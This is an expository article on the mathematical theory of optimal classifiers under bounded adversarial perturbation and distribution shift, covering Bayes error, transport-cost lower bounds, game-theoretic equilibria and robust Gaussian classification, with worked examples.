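# Optimal classifiers under adversarial perturbation and distribution shift

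## The best classifier before anything is altered, and three ways inputs can change

In machine learning and statistics, a classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may sort emails into spam and ordinary mail, loan applicants into those who will repay and those who won't, or photographs by the object they show. Statisticians have known since the first half of the twentieth century which rule makes the fewest errors when new inputs come from the same source as the ones the designer studied. That rule usually stops being the best once the inputs change, for instance because a spammer rewords a message or a bank's customers differ from last year's. The theory of optimal classifiers under adversarial perturbation and distribution shift concerns which rule is best after such changes, how much error is unavoidable, and which alterations benefit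 the person who makes them.

Altering inputs changes the distribution of each class, and the best classifier for altered inputs is the ordinary best classifier for the changed distributions. But the changes often depend on the classifier, so one has to find the two together.

### The Bayes classifier

Take two classes, 0 and 1. The class frequencies π0 and π1 are the shares of all inputs that belong to each class. The class distributions p0 and p1 describe what the inputs of each class look like: p0(x) is the density of class 0 at the input x, and p0(A) is the probability that an input of class 0 lands in the set A. A classifier is then nothing more than a choice of A, the set of inputs on which it predicts 1. It errs on inputs of class 0 inside A and on inputs of class 1 outside A:

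error rate = π0 · p0(A) + π1 · p1(outside A)

There are infinitely many sets to choose from, but the choice at one input has no effect on the error at any other, so the designer can settle each input separately. Predicting 1 at x adds π0 · p0(x) to the error, and predicting 0 adds π1 · p1(x). Taking the smaller of the two means predicting 1 exactly when

p1(x) / p0(x) ≥ π0 / π1

The left side is the likelihood ratio. The rule is the Bayes classifier, and its error rate is the Bayes error.

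The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) introduces the Bayes classifier with the example of guessing the sex of abalone, a type of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. The rule is to guess whichever sex is more common at each ring count. On the book's tidied-up data, this means guessing "male" up to 8 rings and "female" from 9. The guesses are poor because males and females are nearly equal in number at most ring counts, but no rule based on ring counts alone can do better. On the real data, the best rule isn't exactly a single cutoff, according to the book's notes. In general, the Bayes classifier puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is equivalent to a threshold on the input only when the ratio always rises or always falls as the input grows.

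Unequal costs change only the cut-off. If a false alarm (predicting 1 for an input of class 0) costs a and a miss costs b, the same comparison gives the cut-off (π0 · a) / (π1 · b). In an example from *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, class 1 occurs once in a million inputs, a false alarm costs 100 and a correct detection earns 1,000,000. A miss forgoes that million, so b is 1,000,000 and the cut-off is about 100. The best classifier therefore predicts 1 whenever an input is more than about 100 times as likely under class 1 as under class 0, even though class 1 is so rare.

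All this assumes that the designer knows p0 and p1. In practice nobody can write down the density of photographs of cats, so designers fit classifiers to samples. The assumption is still useful because any error that remains under it can't come from a shortage of data.

### A worked example: two bell curves

Let class 0 follow N(−1, 1), the normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and let class 1 follow N(1, 1). The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

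−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

Because the classes are equally frequent, the cut-off is 1 for the ratio and 0 for its logarithm, so the Bayes classifier predicts 1 when x is at least 0. It misclassifies an input of class 1 when the input is more than one standard deviation below the class mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. By symmetry, the error rate for class 0 is the same, so the Bayes error is 15.9%.

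Now suppose class 0 is nine times as common as class 1. The condition becomes 2x ≥ log 9, and the cut-off moves up to 1.10. The error rate drops to 7.0%, but the rule now catches only 46% of class 1. To catch more, the designer can give misses more weight, or cap the false-alarm rate and maximize detections under that cap. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule under such a cap is also a threshold on the likelihood ratio. With the cap at 5%, the cut-off here is 0.645, and the rule catches 64% of class 1.

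### Bayes error and total variation

With equal frequencies, the error rate of the classifier that predicts 1 on A is

½ · [p0(A) + 1 − p1(A)] = ½ · [1 − (p1(A) − p0(A))]

To make this small, choose the set on which the probabilities of the two classes differ most. That largest difference is the total variation distance between p0 and p1, so

Bayes error = ½ · (1 − total variation distance)

When the two distributions are identical, their distance is 0 and the Bayes error is one half, the same as tossing a coin. The error falls to zero when they never overlap and the distance is 1. For the two bell curves, the best set is everything from 0 upwards, which has probability 84.1% under class 1 and 15.9% under class 0. The distance is 68.3%, and the Bayes error is half of the remaining 31.7%, which is again 15.9%.

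A second way to compute the same distance, unlike the first, still works when an attacker can alter the inputs. It uses a coupling, which pairs all the mass of one distribution with all the mass of the other. Suppose p0 puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, while p1 puts half at 1 and half at 3. One coupling pairs 0 with 1 and 1 with 3. Another pairs the mass at 1 with the mass at 1, which leaves 0 to pair with 3. (A coupling may also split the mass at a point, pairing a quarter at 0 with 1 and another quarter at 0 with 3.) The first coupling pairs all the mass with mass at a different point, while the second does so for only half, and no coupling can make that share smaller. The smallest possible share is the total variation distance, so here the distance is one half and the Bayes error is therefore a quarter. This matches a direct calculation, since the class is certain at 0 and 3, and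 half of all inputs lie at 1, where a guess is wrong half the time.

Which coupling is best depends on what one counts. The second moves the least mass, but it moves some of that mass a distance of 3, while the first moves none further than 2. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) count only the mass whose partner is further away than an attacker can bridge. They recover the ordinary Bayes error when the attacker's reach is zero.

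The last tool is the push-forward, which is the distribution you get by applying a map to every draw from another distribution. Pushing p0 forward by the map x + 1 puts half the mass at 1 and half at 2. A map that sends both 0 and 1 to 1 puts all the mass at 1. Because a map sends each point to only one destination, it can merge point masses but cannot split them. Describing an attacker who tosses a coin to decide where to move an input therefore requires a coupling.

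### Three ways inputs change

The two bell curves, with equal frequencies and the cut-off at 0, are enough to show how the kinds of change differ.

**An attacker can move each input up to a fixed distance.** This distance is the perturbation budget, ε, and moves within it carry no penalty. A classifier's adversarial risk is its error rate when the attacker moves every input to the point within reach that does the most harm. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can push class 0 up by 0.5 and class 1 down by 0.5, so the push-forwards are N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1). The total variation distance between the classes falls from 68.3% to 38.3%, and the error rate rises to 30.9%. No other classifier would do better, because the attacker could make the same two shifts against any of them, and 30.9% is the Bayes error of the shifted pair.

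The altered input keeps the label it had before the alteration, though not all of the literature uses this convention. Pydi and Jog contrast it with a definition that scores the classifier against the true label at the new position, so that a classifier that matches the truth everywhere has zero risk whatever the budget. With the original label, alterations can cause errors even in a classifier that is perfect on unaltered data, and zero risk is possible only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. The convention makes sense as long as ε is too small to change what the input depicts. If ε were large enough to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the classifier would be marked wrong for answering "dog".

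**An agent alters an input only if the benefit outweighs the loss from moving.** Suppose each agent gains one unit of utility from being classified as 1 and loses one unit per unit of distance moved. Agents less than 1 below the cut-off then move up to it, and those further down stay put. The inputs from which moving is worthwhile form the profitable region, here from −1 to 0. Half of class 0 is now classified as 1, the classifier still misses 2.3% of class 1, and the error rate is 26.1%. Unlike the attacker, these agents aren't trying to cause errors, and many of those who move belong to class 1 and are therefore classified correctly.

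**The whole distribution shifts.** If both classes drift up by 1, to N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the old cut-off passes half of class 0 and misses 2.3% of class 1. The error rate is 26.1%, the same as when agents change their inputs to pass, so the error rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. A plot of the inputs can, because agents' changes leave a gap just below 0 and a heap at 0, while drift leaves two intact bell curves. After the drift the classes are as far apart as before, so moving the cut-off to 1 brings the error back to 15.9%. When agents change their inputs to pass, a new cut-off alters which of them do so, and the designer has to allow for that before choosing it.

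Some shifts happen on their own, but the deployed classifier can also cause them. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the example of a video platform that ranks content by predicted watch time. A high prediction puts a video near the top, where more people watch it. Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative predictions. Here too, each new classifier changes what the designer is trying to predict.

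### Who moves first, and who knows what

| Change | First move | What the designer knows | What the other side knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack within a budget | Designer fixes the classifier | p0, p1 and ε | The classifier, the input and its true label |
| Paid alteration | Designer commits to a rule | p0, p1, and what agents gain and pay | The rule, their own input, their own gain and cost |
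| Shift by itself | Nobody reacts to anybody | Old data, perhaps a limit on the shift | (no other side) |
| Shift caused by the classifier | Designer deploys a classifier | Old data, perhaps how people respond | The predictions, often not the rule behind them |

These are the usual assumptions, but some models use different ones. For example, an intruder and a guard may have to choose at the same time.

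The first row is deliberately pessimistic, since real attackers can seldom inspect the classifier. But secrecy is weak protection. *When Not to Classify* (2017) lists, among the prominent attacks, some that work out an undisclosed decision rule by sending it many queries, even random ones. Also, a guarantee against an attacker who knows everything holds against one who knows less and has the same budget.

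With two classes, moving second need not give the attacker much advantage. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) treat the attack as a zero-sum game, in which the designer's loss is the attacker's gain. They prove that for inputs in Euclidean space the game has a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, meaning a classifier and a pair of moved distributions such that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. The attacker could therefore announce the moved distributions in advance and do just as much damage. For the bell curves, the cut-off at 0 and the two shifts by 0.5 are best responses to each other. The argument does not carry over to agents who pay to change their inputs, because their gains are not the designer's losses. A lender may well do better by publishing a rule and sticking to it than by revising it after every round of applications, but it may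 also do worse, depending on the costs.

### Altered inputs, corrupted training data, and where the subject came from

All these changes affect the inputs to a classifier that has already been trained. When an attacker makes the change, security researchers call it evasion. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, usually to make the classifier worse overall or to plant a hidden trigger in it. Poisoning is a different problem with a different theory.

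The problem of classifying unaltered inputs was largely solved by the 1950s. Wald set out the general theory of minimising expected loss in 1939, and engineers used it during the Second World War to interpret noisy radar signals. In the 1960s Peter Huber asked which test is best when a known fraction of the data is bad. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game against senders who can disguise their messages at a cost. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2013, used gradients to search for inputs that evade a trained classifier. At about the same time, Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny alterations to an image could change the output of an otherwise very accurate deep neural network. Most of the recent mathematics of adversarial risk was developed after that discovery.

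## Six points on a line: an attack as a pairing of the two classes

Suppose every input is a single number. Class 0 has a third of its mass at each of 0, 2 and 5, and class 1 has a third at each of 3, 6 and 9. The classes are equally frequent, so each of the six points has probability 1/6. No point belongs to both classes, so a classifier that predicts class 1 at 3, 6 and 9 and class 0 at the other three points makes no errors, and the Bayes error is 0.

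Now suppose an attacker can move each input by up to ε = 0.75. The points 2 and 3 are 1 apart, so the attacker can move both to 2.5, where the classifier must give them the same answer. Since 2 has label 0 and 3 has label 1, that answer is wrong for one of them. The attacker can do the same with 5 and 6 at 5.5. Every classifier therefore fails on at least one point of each pair, so its adversarial risk is at least 2/6 = 1/3.

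A cut-off at 7 reaches this bound. It sacrifices 3 and 6, which lie on the wrong side anyway, and it is right about the other four points whatever the attacker does, since 5 can rise only to 5.75 and 9 can fall only to 8.25. So the lowest possible adversarial risk is exactly 1/3. Other rules reach it too, and some natural ones don't:

| Inputs on which the rule predicts 1 | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under attack | Adversarial risk |
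| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2.5 up to 4, and from 5.5 | none | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 |
| From 5.5 | 3 | 3, 5, 6 | 1/2 |
| From 4 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 1/3 |
| From 7 | 3, 6 | 3, 6 | 1/3 |
| From 2.8 up to 4, and from 5.8 | none | 3, 6 | 1/3 |

The rule in the top row is a Bayes classifier with boundaries halfway between 2 and 3 and halfway between 5 and 6. Under attack it does worse than a coin toss, because the attacker can push both members of each pair across the boundary. The rule in the bottom row is also a Bayes classifier, but its boundaries are just beyond where the attacker can move 2 and 5, so it fails on only one member of each pair. The two rules classify unaltered data identically, because they differ only where no unaltered input falls. The bottom rule is therefore more robust without being less accurate on unaltered data. This is possible because the points are isolated, and it generally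 isn't when the classes overlap.

The attacker can force the same error. Suppose the attacker moves 2 and 3 to 2.5, moves 5 and 6 to 5.5, and leaves 0 and 9 alone. Class 0 now lies at 0, 2.5 and 5.5, and class 1 at 2.5, 5.5 and 9. The moved classes share two thirds of their mass, so their total variation distance is 1/3 and their Bayes error is ½ · (1 − 1/3) = 1/3. These moves don't depend on the classifier, and even a designer who knew them in advance could not get the error below 1/3.

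### The transport cost D_ε

For a general pair of distributions, let A again be the region on which the classifier predicts 1, and let B be the rest of the space. An input of class 0 is in danger if it lies in A or within ε of A. Write A^ε for that enlarged region. An input of class 1 is in danger if it lies in B^ε, so

adversarial risk = ½ · [p0(A^ε) + p1(B^ε)]

For the cut-off at 7, A^ε begins at 6.25 and contains none of class 0, while B^ε extends to 7.75 and contains two thirds of class 1. The risk is ½ · (0 + 2/3) = 1/3, as in the table. The two enlarged regions overlap in a strip of width 2ε around the boundary, and any input in that strip counts as an error, whatever its class.

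The argument about pairs carries over. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call two inputs adversarially indistinguishable if the attacker can move both to the same place. In ordinary space this means that they lie at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can then bring both to the midpoint. Take any coupling of the two classes. Of two partners at most 2ε apart, a classifier can be safely right about one at most. Of two partners further apart, it may be right about both. The share of inputs that the classifier gets right is therefore at most

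½ · (1 + share of mass paired over more than 2ε)

This holds for every coupling, so the tightest bound comes from the coupling that pairs the least mass over more than 2ε. That smallest share is the transport cost D_ε, and every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least

½ · (1 − D_ε)

One coupling pairs 2 with 3, 5 with 6, and 0 with 9. Only the last pair, which carries 1/3 of the probability mass, is more than 1.5 apart. No coupling can reduce this share, because the point 0 has no class 1 input within 1.5. Hence D_ε and the bound are both 1/3.

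At ε = 0 the cost D_ε is the total variation distance, but for ε > 0 it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Pydi and Jog give the example of three distributions, each concentrated at one point, at 0, 2ε and 4ε. D_ε is 0 between neighbours but 1 between the outer two, which is more than the sum of the two values between neighbours.

### Why some classifier reaches the bound

So far, D_ε only limits what a classifier can achieve. The other half of the theorem is that some classifier reaches this limit or comes arbitrarily close to it. For finite data with equal masses, this follows from a classical result about graphs. The graph here has the points of class 0 on the left and those of class 1 on the right, with an edge between two points of opposite classes if they are at most 2ε apart. A matching is a set of edges that share no points, and a cover is a set of points that includes at least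 one end of every edge. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest matching and the smallest cover have the same size.

The largest matching gives D_ε, because the points it leaves unmatched have to be paired at distances greater than 2ε. The smallest cover gives a classifier, which predicts 1 within ε of every class 1 point outside the cover and 0 elsewhere. Every class 0 point outside the cover is more than 2ε from all of those class 1 points, so the attacker can't push it into the region where the classifier predicts 1. The classifier therefore fails only on points in the cover. In the six-point case, the graph has two lines, 2–3 and 5–6, and four smallest covers. The cover {3, 6} corresponds to the cut-off at 7, and {3, 5} to the cut-off at 4.

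The matching must contain as many pairs as possible. With ε = 1, the points 3 and 5 are also close enough to pair, but pairing them first leaves 2 and 6 without partners and suggests that an attack forces an error of only 1/6 on every classifier. Pairing 2 with 3 and 5 with 6 gives the correct figure of 1/3.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, turns the matching into an algorithm, adapted from Harel and Mannor's work on statistical testing. With n points per class and an average of k possible partners per point, its running time grows like k · n · √n, which is manageable even for image datasets. The result describes the sample but may not hold for the underlying distributions. Samples are sparse in high dimensions, so points with close partners in the full distribution may have none in the sample. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples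 needed for a good estimate of D_ε grows exponentially with the dimension.

For general distributions, Strassen's theorem takes the place of the graph theorem. Take a closed set C, that is, a set that contains its own boundary. The class 1 mass in C can find partners within 2ε only in C^2ε, the set of points within 2ε of C. If C holds more mass of class 1 than C^2ε holds of class 0, the excess has to pair over a greater distance. So D_ε is at least p1(C) − p0(C^2ε) for every choice of C. Strassen proved that the best choice closes the gap:

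D_ε = the largest value of p1(C) − p0(C^2ε) over closed sets C

(When no set attains the largest value, one can get as close to it as one likes.)

A good C turns into a good classifier by enlarging it once. Predict 1 on C^ε. The attacker can't move an input out of C^ε if it started in C, so the rule is safely right about at least p1(C) of class 1. The only inputs of class 0 that the attacker can push into C^ε started within 2ε of C. The adversarial risk is therefore at most ½ · [1 − p1(C) + p0(C^2ε)], which is ½ · (1 − D_ε) for the best C. Together with the bound from pairing, this gives

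lowest adversarial risk = ½ · (1 − D_ε)

In the six-point case, C can be the single point 9, which holds a third of class 1 and has no class 0 mass within 1.5. C can also be the set of 3, 6 and 9, which holds all of class 1 and has two thirds of class 0 within 1.5. In both cases, the class 1 share exceeds the class 0 share by 1/3. The classifier built from 9 alone misclassifies 3 and 6 even without an attack, while the one built from all three points makes no errors on unaltered data.

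Bhagoji and colleagues and Pydi and Jog both published forms of this theorem in 2019. Bhagoji and colleagues define the attack by listing, for each input, the places to which the attacker may move it, so their result doesn't need a distance. The proof through Strassen's theorem is Pydi and Jog's, and it uses only closed regions. Both groups point out that anyone who can guess a coupling and a classifier that give the same number has proved that both are optimal, without searching through all couplings or all classifiers. Here, the pairing 2–3, 5–6, 0–9 and the cut-off at 7 give the same number, so both are optimal.

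### How the optimum grows with the budget

The lowest adversarial risk for the six points rises in two steps as ε grows. Below ε = 0.5 the attacker can't bring any two points of different classes together, and the risk is 0. At ε = 0.5 the pairs 2–3 and 5–6 meet, and the risk jumps to 1/3. It stays there until ε = 2. More pairs can meet before then, such as 0 and 3 at ε = 1.5, but 9 is still too far from every point of the other class, so the attacker can't form a third pair. At ε = 2 the attacker can pair 0 with 3, 2 with 6 and 5 with 9, since none of these distances exceeds 4. The risk is then 1/2, which means no classifier does better than random guessing.

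The number 4 is the infinity-Wasserstein distance between the two classes, which is the smallest r for which one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any mass further than r. Pydi and Jog prove that D_ε is 0 exactly when this distance is at most 2ε. The attacker needs a budget of only half this distance because it can move both classes towards each other.

Pydi and Jog also derive a less useful lower bound on the risk from the more common Wasserstein distances, which average the distance travelled, or its pth power, over all the mass. The ordinary version, p = 1, puts the six-point classes 11/3 apart, and at ε = 2 it gives a bound of only about 4%, while the true risk is 50%. Raising p helps, but the bound never exceeds 1/6. Pydi and Jog warn that such bounds are often too loose for use, and they work with D_ε directly.

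### Moving points and moving distributions

Pydi and Jog prove that an attacker who can move each input by at most ε can cause exactly as much error as one who can replace each class distribution with any distribution within infinity-Wasserstein distance ε of it.

Any attack pairs each original input with a new position at most ε away, so the new distribution lies within infinity-Wasserstein distance ε of the old one. Conversely, if a new distribution lies within that distance, there is a coupling of old and new in which no pair is more than ε apart. The attacker can move each input to its partner in this coupling, choosing at random in the right proportions when there are several. The classifier's error depends only on where inputs end up and which class they came from, so it is the same whether we describe the change as an attack or as a distribution shift.

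The random choice can matter. Suppose class 0 has half its mass at 2 and half at 4, class 1 has all its mass at 3, and ε = 0.5. Every input of class 1 can pair with either point of class 0, so D_ε = 0 and no classifier can get its error below 1/2. To achieve this without seeing the classifier, the attacker moves 2 to 2.5 and 4 to 3.5, and tosses a coin for each input at 3 to send it to 2.5 or 3.5. If the attacker always sent 3 to the same place, a designer who knew which place could get the error down to 1/4. Pydi and Jog prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that a fixed map is always enough for an attacker who sees the classifier first. According to Dohmatob, the coin is also unnecessary when both classes have densities, because no single point then has mass that must be split.

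The equivalence depends on the limit applying to each move. An attacker who only has to keep the average move below ε can move a few inputs far, and is at least as strong as one who must keep every move below ε.

### Why the order of moves does not matter

With two classes, an attacker who may move inputs at random loses nothing by announcing the attack in advance. This is because D_ε is also the smallest total variation distance that the attacker can create between the moved classes. Pydi and Jog prove this second description of D_ε for any space in which every two points have a midpoint.

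The attacker can reduce the total variation distance between the classes to at most D_ε by taking the best coupling, moving both inputs of every pair at most 2ε apart to their midpoint, and leaving the rest alone. The moved classes then coincide on all the mass that came together. No attack can get below D_ε, because any mass the moved classes share corresponds to original mass that can be paired within 2ε. Where the moved classes overlap, a class 0 input is coupled to its new position, that position to a moved class 1 input at the same place, and that input to its original position. The first and last links are moves of at most ε, and the middle one covers no distance, so the two inputs started at most 2ε apart. Bhagoji and colleagues use the same chain of three couplings to connect attacks with transport costs.

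An attacker who goes first thus leaves the designer with a Bayes error of ½ · (1 − D_ε), which is also the lowest adversarial risk that a designer who goes first can reach. Even a random classifier can't beat the Bayes error against the attacker's announced distributions, so the designer gains nothing from using one when there are only two classes. With three or more classes, random classifiers can help.

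The result depends on the attacker having a fixed budget. Pydi and Jog contrast it with a result of Pinot and colleagues, who replaced the budget with a penalty on movement and proved that the resulting game has no Nash equilibrium.

*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) extends the theory to surrogate losses, the smooth penalties that training minimises because minimising the error rate is computationally intractable. The order of moves again makes no difference, for point masses as well as densities. The paper also shows that a function and a pair of moved distributions are both optimal if and only if the function has the lowest ordinary loss on the moved distributions and the moved distributions are the most harmful ones for that function.

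The six points show why a designer can't drop the condition on the attack. After the attacker has brought the pairs together at 2.5 and 5.5, the cut-off at 7 and the rule that predicts 1 from 2.5 up to 4 and from 5.5 upward are both Bayes classifiers for the moved distributions, because each is wrong about one member of each pair, an error of 1/3. The attacker can't raise the error of the cut-off at 7 above 1/3, but can raise the other rule's error to 2/3 by pushing 3 and 6 just below the boundaries at 2.5 and 5.5 instead of onto them. An adversarial Bayes classifier is always an ordinary Bayes classifier for the worst moved distributions, but an ordinary Bayes classifier for those distributions may not be an adversarial one if they don't determine every prediction.

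This weakens the advice Dohmatob draws from the theorem. Adversarial training, the standard defence, keeps generating new attacks against the current classifier as it learns. Dohmatob suggests instead training in the ordinary way on data already attacked optimally. On the six points, that training could end with either rule. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest adjusting the classifier and the attack together, which at least involves repeatedly checking whether the attack is still the most harmful.

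The best moved distributions could also explain transfer attacks, in which an input altered to fool one neural network also fools another. These distributions are a worst-case attack on every optimal function, so they depend on the data and not on the particular network. This explanation is plausible for networks close to the optimum, but it doesn't directly cover networks far from it. Frank and Niles-Weed leave open how to compute the optimal attacks.

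### Unequal class frequencies

Suppose class 0 is twice as common as class 1, so each point of class 0 accounts for 2/9 of all inputs and each point of class 1 for 1/9. With ε = 0.75 the classifier still has to fail on one member of each pair, but it should fail on the class 1 point. The cut-off at 7 fails on 3 and 6 and has an adversarial risk of 2/9. The cut-off at 4 fails on 3 and 5 and has a risk of 1/3, so it is no longer optimal.

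In general, let class 0 be T times as common as class 1, with T at least 1. There is then more class 0 mass than class 1 mass, and a coupling can't pair all of it. The attacker needs partners only for class 1 and can pick the most convenient part of class 0. Write q for the distribution of the part picked. It can be any distribution that nowhere has more mass than T times p0. Pydi and Jog prove that

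lowest adversarial risk = 1/(T + 1) · [1 − the smallest D_ε between p1 and any such q]

For the six points with T = 2, q may put up to two thirds of its mass on any one point of class 0. However q distributes its mass, the point 9 has no partner, so the minimum transport cost is 1/3 and the risk is ⅓ · (1 − 1/3) = 2/9. The proof needs a version of Strassen's theorem for distributions of unequal total mass, which Pydi and Jog also provide. The order of moves still does not affect the risk.

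### Where the mathematics needed repair

The formula with 2ε relies on midpoints. If inputs can only be whole numbers, an attacker with ε = 0.75 can't move anything, and the lowest adversarial risk for the six points is 0. But 2 and 3 are less than 1.5 apart, so ½ · (1 − D_ε) gives 1/3. Bhagoji and colleagues' version gives the right answer here because it depends directly on whether the attacker can move two inputs to the same place. Dohmatob lists common settings in which midpoints exist, including all closed convex subsets of Euclidean space.

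The enlarged region A^ε may not have a defined probability, because probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. The usual choice is the Borel sets, which one can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog show that for every positive ε there is a Borel region whose enlargement is not a Borel set, so the adversarial risk of the corresponding classifier is undefined. No practical classifier has such a region, but a theorem about the best of all classifiers has to account for this case, and Pydi and Jog report that neglecting it has led to incorrect proofs.

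There are several ways around it:

- Allow only closed regions. Their enlargements are closed as well, so all the probabilities exist, and Pydi and Jog took this route in 2019.
- Add the boundary to every enlarged region. This makes the enlargement closed, but it can give the attacker slightly too much. Take a rule that predicts 1 strictly above 2.75. An input at 2 can reach 2.75 and no further, so it is safe, but the enlarged region with its boundary includes 2. When both classes have densities the difference has probability zero.
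- Assign probabilities to more sets. Every enlargement of a Borel set belongs to a larger family, the universally measurable sets, and Pydi and Jog define the risk there.

There may be no classifier that achieves the lowest possible risk. It might be a limit that classifiers with increasingly intricate regions approach but never reach. For finite data, the smallest cover always gives an optimal classifier. In general, the argument for the ordinary Bayes classifier no longer works, because it chooses the better prediction at each input separately, and the risk at one input now depends on the predictions at all points within ε of it.

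Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that an optimal classifier exists if at least one of the two classes has a density, whichever norm measures the attacker's moves. The paper corrects two errors in the version published at NeurIPS the same year. One was in the definition of a robustness property used in the proof, and the other concerned whether enlarged regions are measurable in arbitrary metric spaces. The earlier theorem didn't require a density and covered fewer norms. The corrected theorem doesn't apply to the six points, because neither class has a density, but the optimal rules there are easy to see directly.

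The proof begins with a sequence of regions whose risks approach the lowest value. Awasthi and colleagues show that some subsequence has enlargements that converge, except possibly on a set of zero volume. The proof uses the density here, because a class with a density has no mass on such a set. They then take a limit of the regions themselves and show that its risk is no higher than the limit of the risks.

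They also show that the designer can do without slivers, meaning parts of a region too thin to contain a ball of radius ε. Shrinking the region by ε and then enlarging it by ε removes the slivers and never increases the adversarial risk, but it can increase the ordinary error. On the six points, the rule that predicts 1 from 2.8 to 4 and from 5.8 onward has a sliver, because the first interval is only 1.2 wide and a ball of radius 0.75 is 1.5 wide. Removing this interval leaves the adversarial risk at 1/3, but the rule then gets 3 wrong even without an attack, so the ordinary error rises from 0 to 1/6.

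Other existence results have different conditions. Bhagoji and colleagues prove existence for attacks whose reachable sets are closed and vary regularly with the input. Pydi and Jog state it for all distributions in Euclidean space, although Frank and Niles-Weed quote the theorem with the added assumption that both classes have densities. In more general spaces, Pydi and Jog guarantee only that the designer and attacker can get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. Awasthi and colleagues left existence open for attackers who rotate an input slightly or rescale its coordinates instead of adding a perturbation.

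## Two bell-shaped classes in many dimensions: which features survive an attack

An input usually has many coordinates, such as the pixels of a photograph, and an attacker can alter all of them a little at once. The best classifier then depends on which coordinates the attacker can make useless. Suppose both classes are normally distributed in d dimensions, class 1 as N(μ, Σ) and class 0 as N(−μ, Σ). The mean μ is now a vector with one entry per coordinate, and the shared covariance matrix Σ describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together.

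Without an attack, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x, so the Bayes classifier is linear. It predicts 1 when w·x is at least 0, where w = Σ⁻¹μ. Its error rate is Q(‖μ‖), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and ‖μ‖ = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) is the distance from either class mean to the midpoint, in standard deviations. For the two bell curves at −1 and 1, this distance is 1 and the error rate is Q(1) = 15.9%.

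### Splitting the mean

Suppose the attacker can add to each input any vector from a convex set that is symmetric about zero. The set might contain all vectors of length at most ε, or all vectors with no entry larger than ε in absolute value. Bhagoji and colleagues solve this case by splitting the mean into a part z, which the attacker erases, and a part y, which remains:

α* = the smallest ‖y‖ over all splits μ = z + y with z in the attacker's set

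This is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably even with thousands of coordinates. The lowest possible adversarial risk is Q(α*).

No classifier can do better because the attacker can shift each class by a constant, as with the two bell curves. Here the shifts are −z for class 1 and z for class 0, which leaves N(y, Σ) and N(−y, Σ), whose Bayes error is Q(‖y‖). The attacker maximizes this error by choosing the split with the smallest ‖y‖.

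One classifier that does as well is the linear rule with weights w = Σ⁻¹y. An attack affects a linear rule only by changing the total w·x, so the same vector is the most harmful for every input of a class. For this rule, that vector is z. If another vector v in the attacker's set changed the total by more than z does, moving z slightly towards v would shorten the remainder y, which is already as short as possible. The attack therefore reduces the mean total for class 1 from w·μ to w·μ − w·z = w·y, which equals α*². The total has standard deviation α*, so the error rate under attack is Q(α*²/α*) = Q(α*). Bhagoji and colleagues get the same equalities from convex duality.

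A curved boundary therefore doesn't help the classifier here, and tailoring the attack to each input doesn't help the attacker. Dohmatob points out that a constant shift of this kind works against every classifier at once, and connects it with the "universal" perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2017. Each of these is a single small vector that fools a neural network on a large share of images.

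### One strong coordinate and 25 weak ones

Let Σ be the identity matrix, so that within each class the coordinates are independent and have variance 1. Let μ have one entry of 1.5 and 25 entries of 0.3. Each weak coordinate carries little information, but the 25 together have length √(25 · 0.09) = 1.5 and are as informative as the strong one. The Bayes classifier uses all 26 coordinates. Since ‖μ‖ = √4.5 ≈ 2.12, it misclassifies 1.7% of unaltered inputs.

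Suppose the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.3. The Bayes classifier weights the strong coordinate by 1.5 and each of the 25 weak ones by 0.3, so its weighted sum has mean 4.5 for class 1 and standard deviation 2.12. The attack lowers the mean by 0.3 · (1.5 + 25 · 0.3) = 2.7, of which 2.25 comes from the weak coordinates. This leaves a mean of 1.8, or 0.85 standard deviations, and the error rate rises to 19.8%.

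When each coordinate has its own limit and Σ is the identity, the solution to the convex program shrinks every entry of μ by ε, or to zero if the entry is smaller than ε. Here the attack removes all the weak entries and reduces the strong one to 1.2, so the adversarial Bayes classifier uses only the first coordinate. It misclassifies Q(1.2) = 11.5% of attacked inputs and Q(1.5) = 6.7% of unaltered ones.

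| Limit per coordinate | Error of the Bayes classifier | Error of the first coordinate alone | Lowest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.3 | 19.8% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The weak coordinates lose their value gradually. With a limit of 0.2, the best rule still uses them, but it weights the first coordinate 13 times as heavily as each of the others, compared with 5 times in the Bayes classifier. With a limit of 0.5, the Bayes classifier is no better than chance, while a classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84% of the time. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) describes a more extreme case, with Gaussian classes for which the Bayes classifier has a tiny error on unaltered data but is wrong at least half the time under attack.

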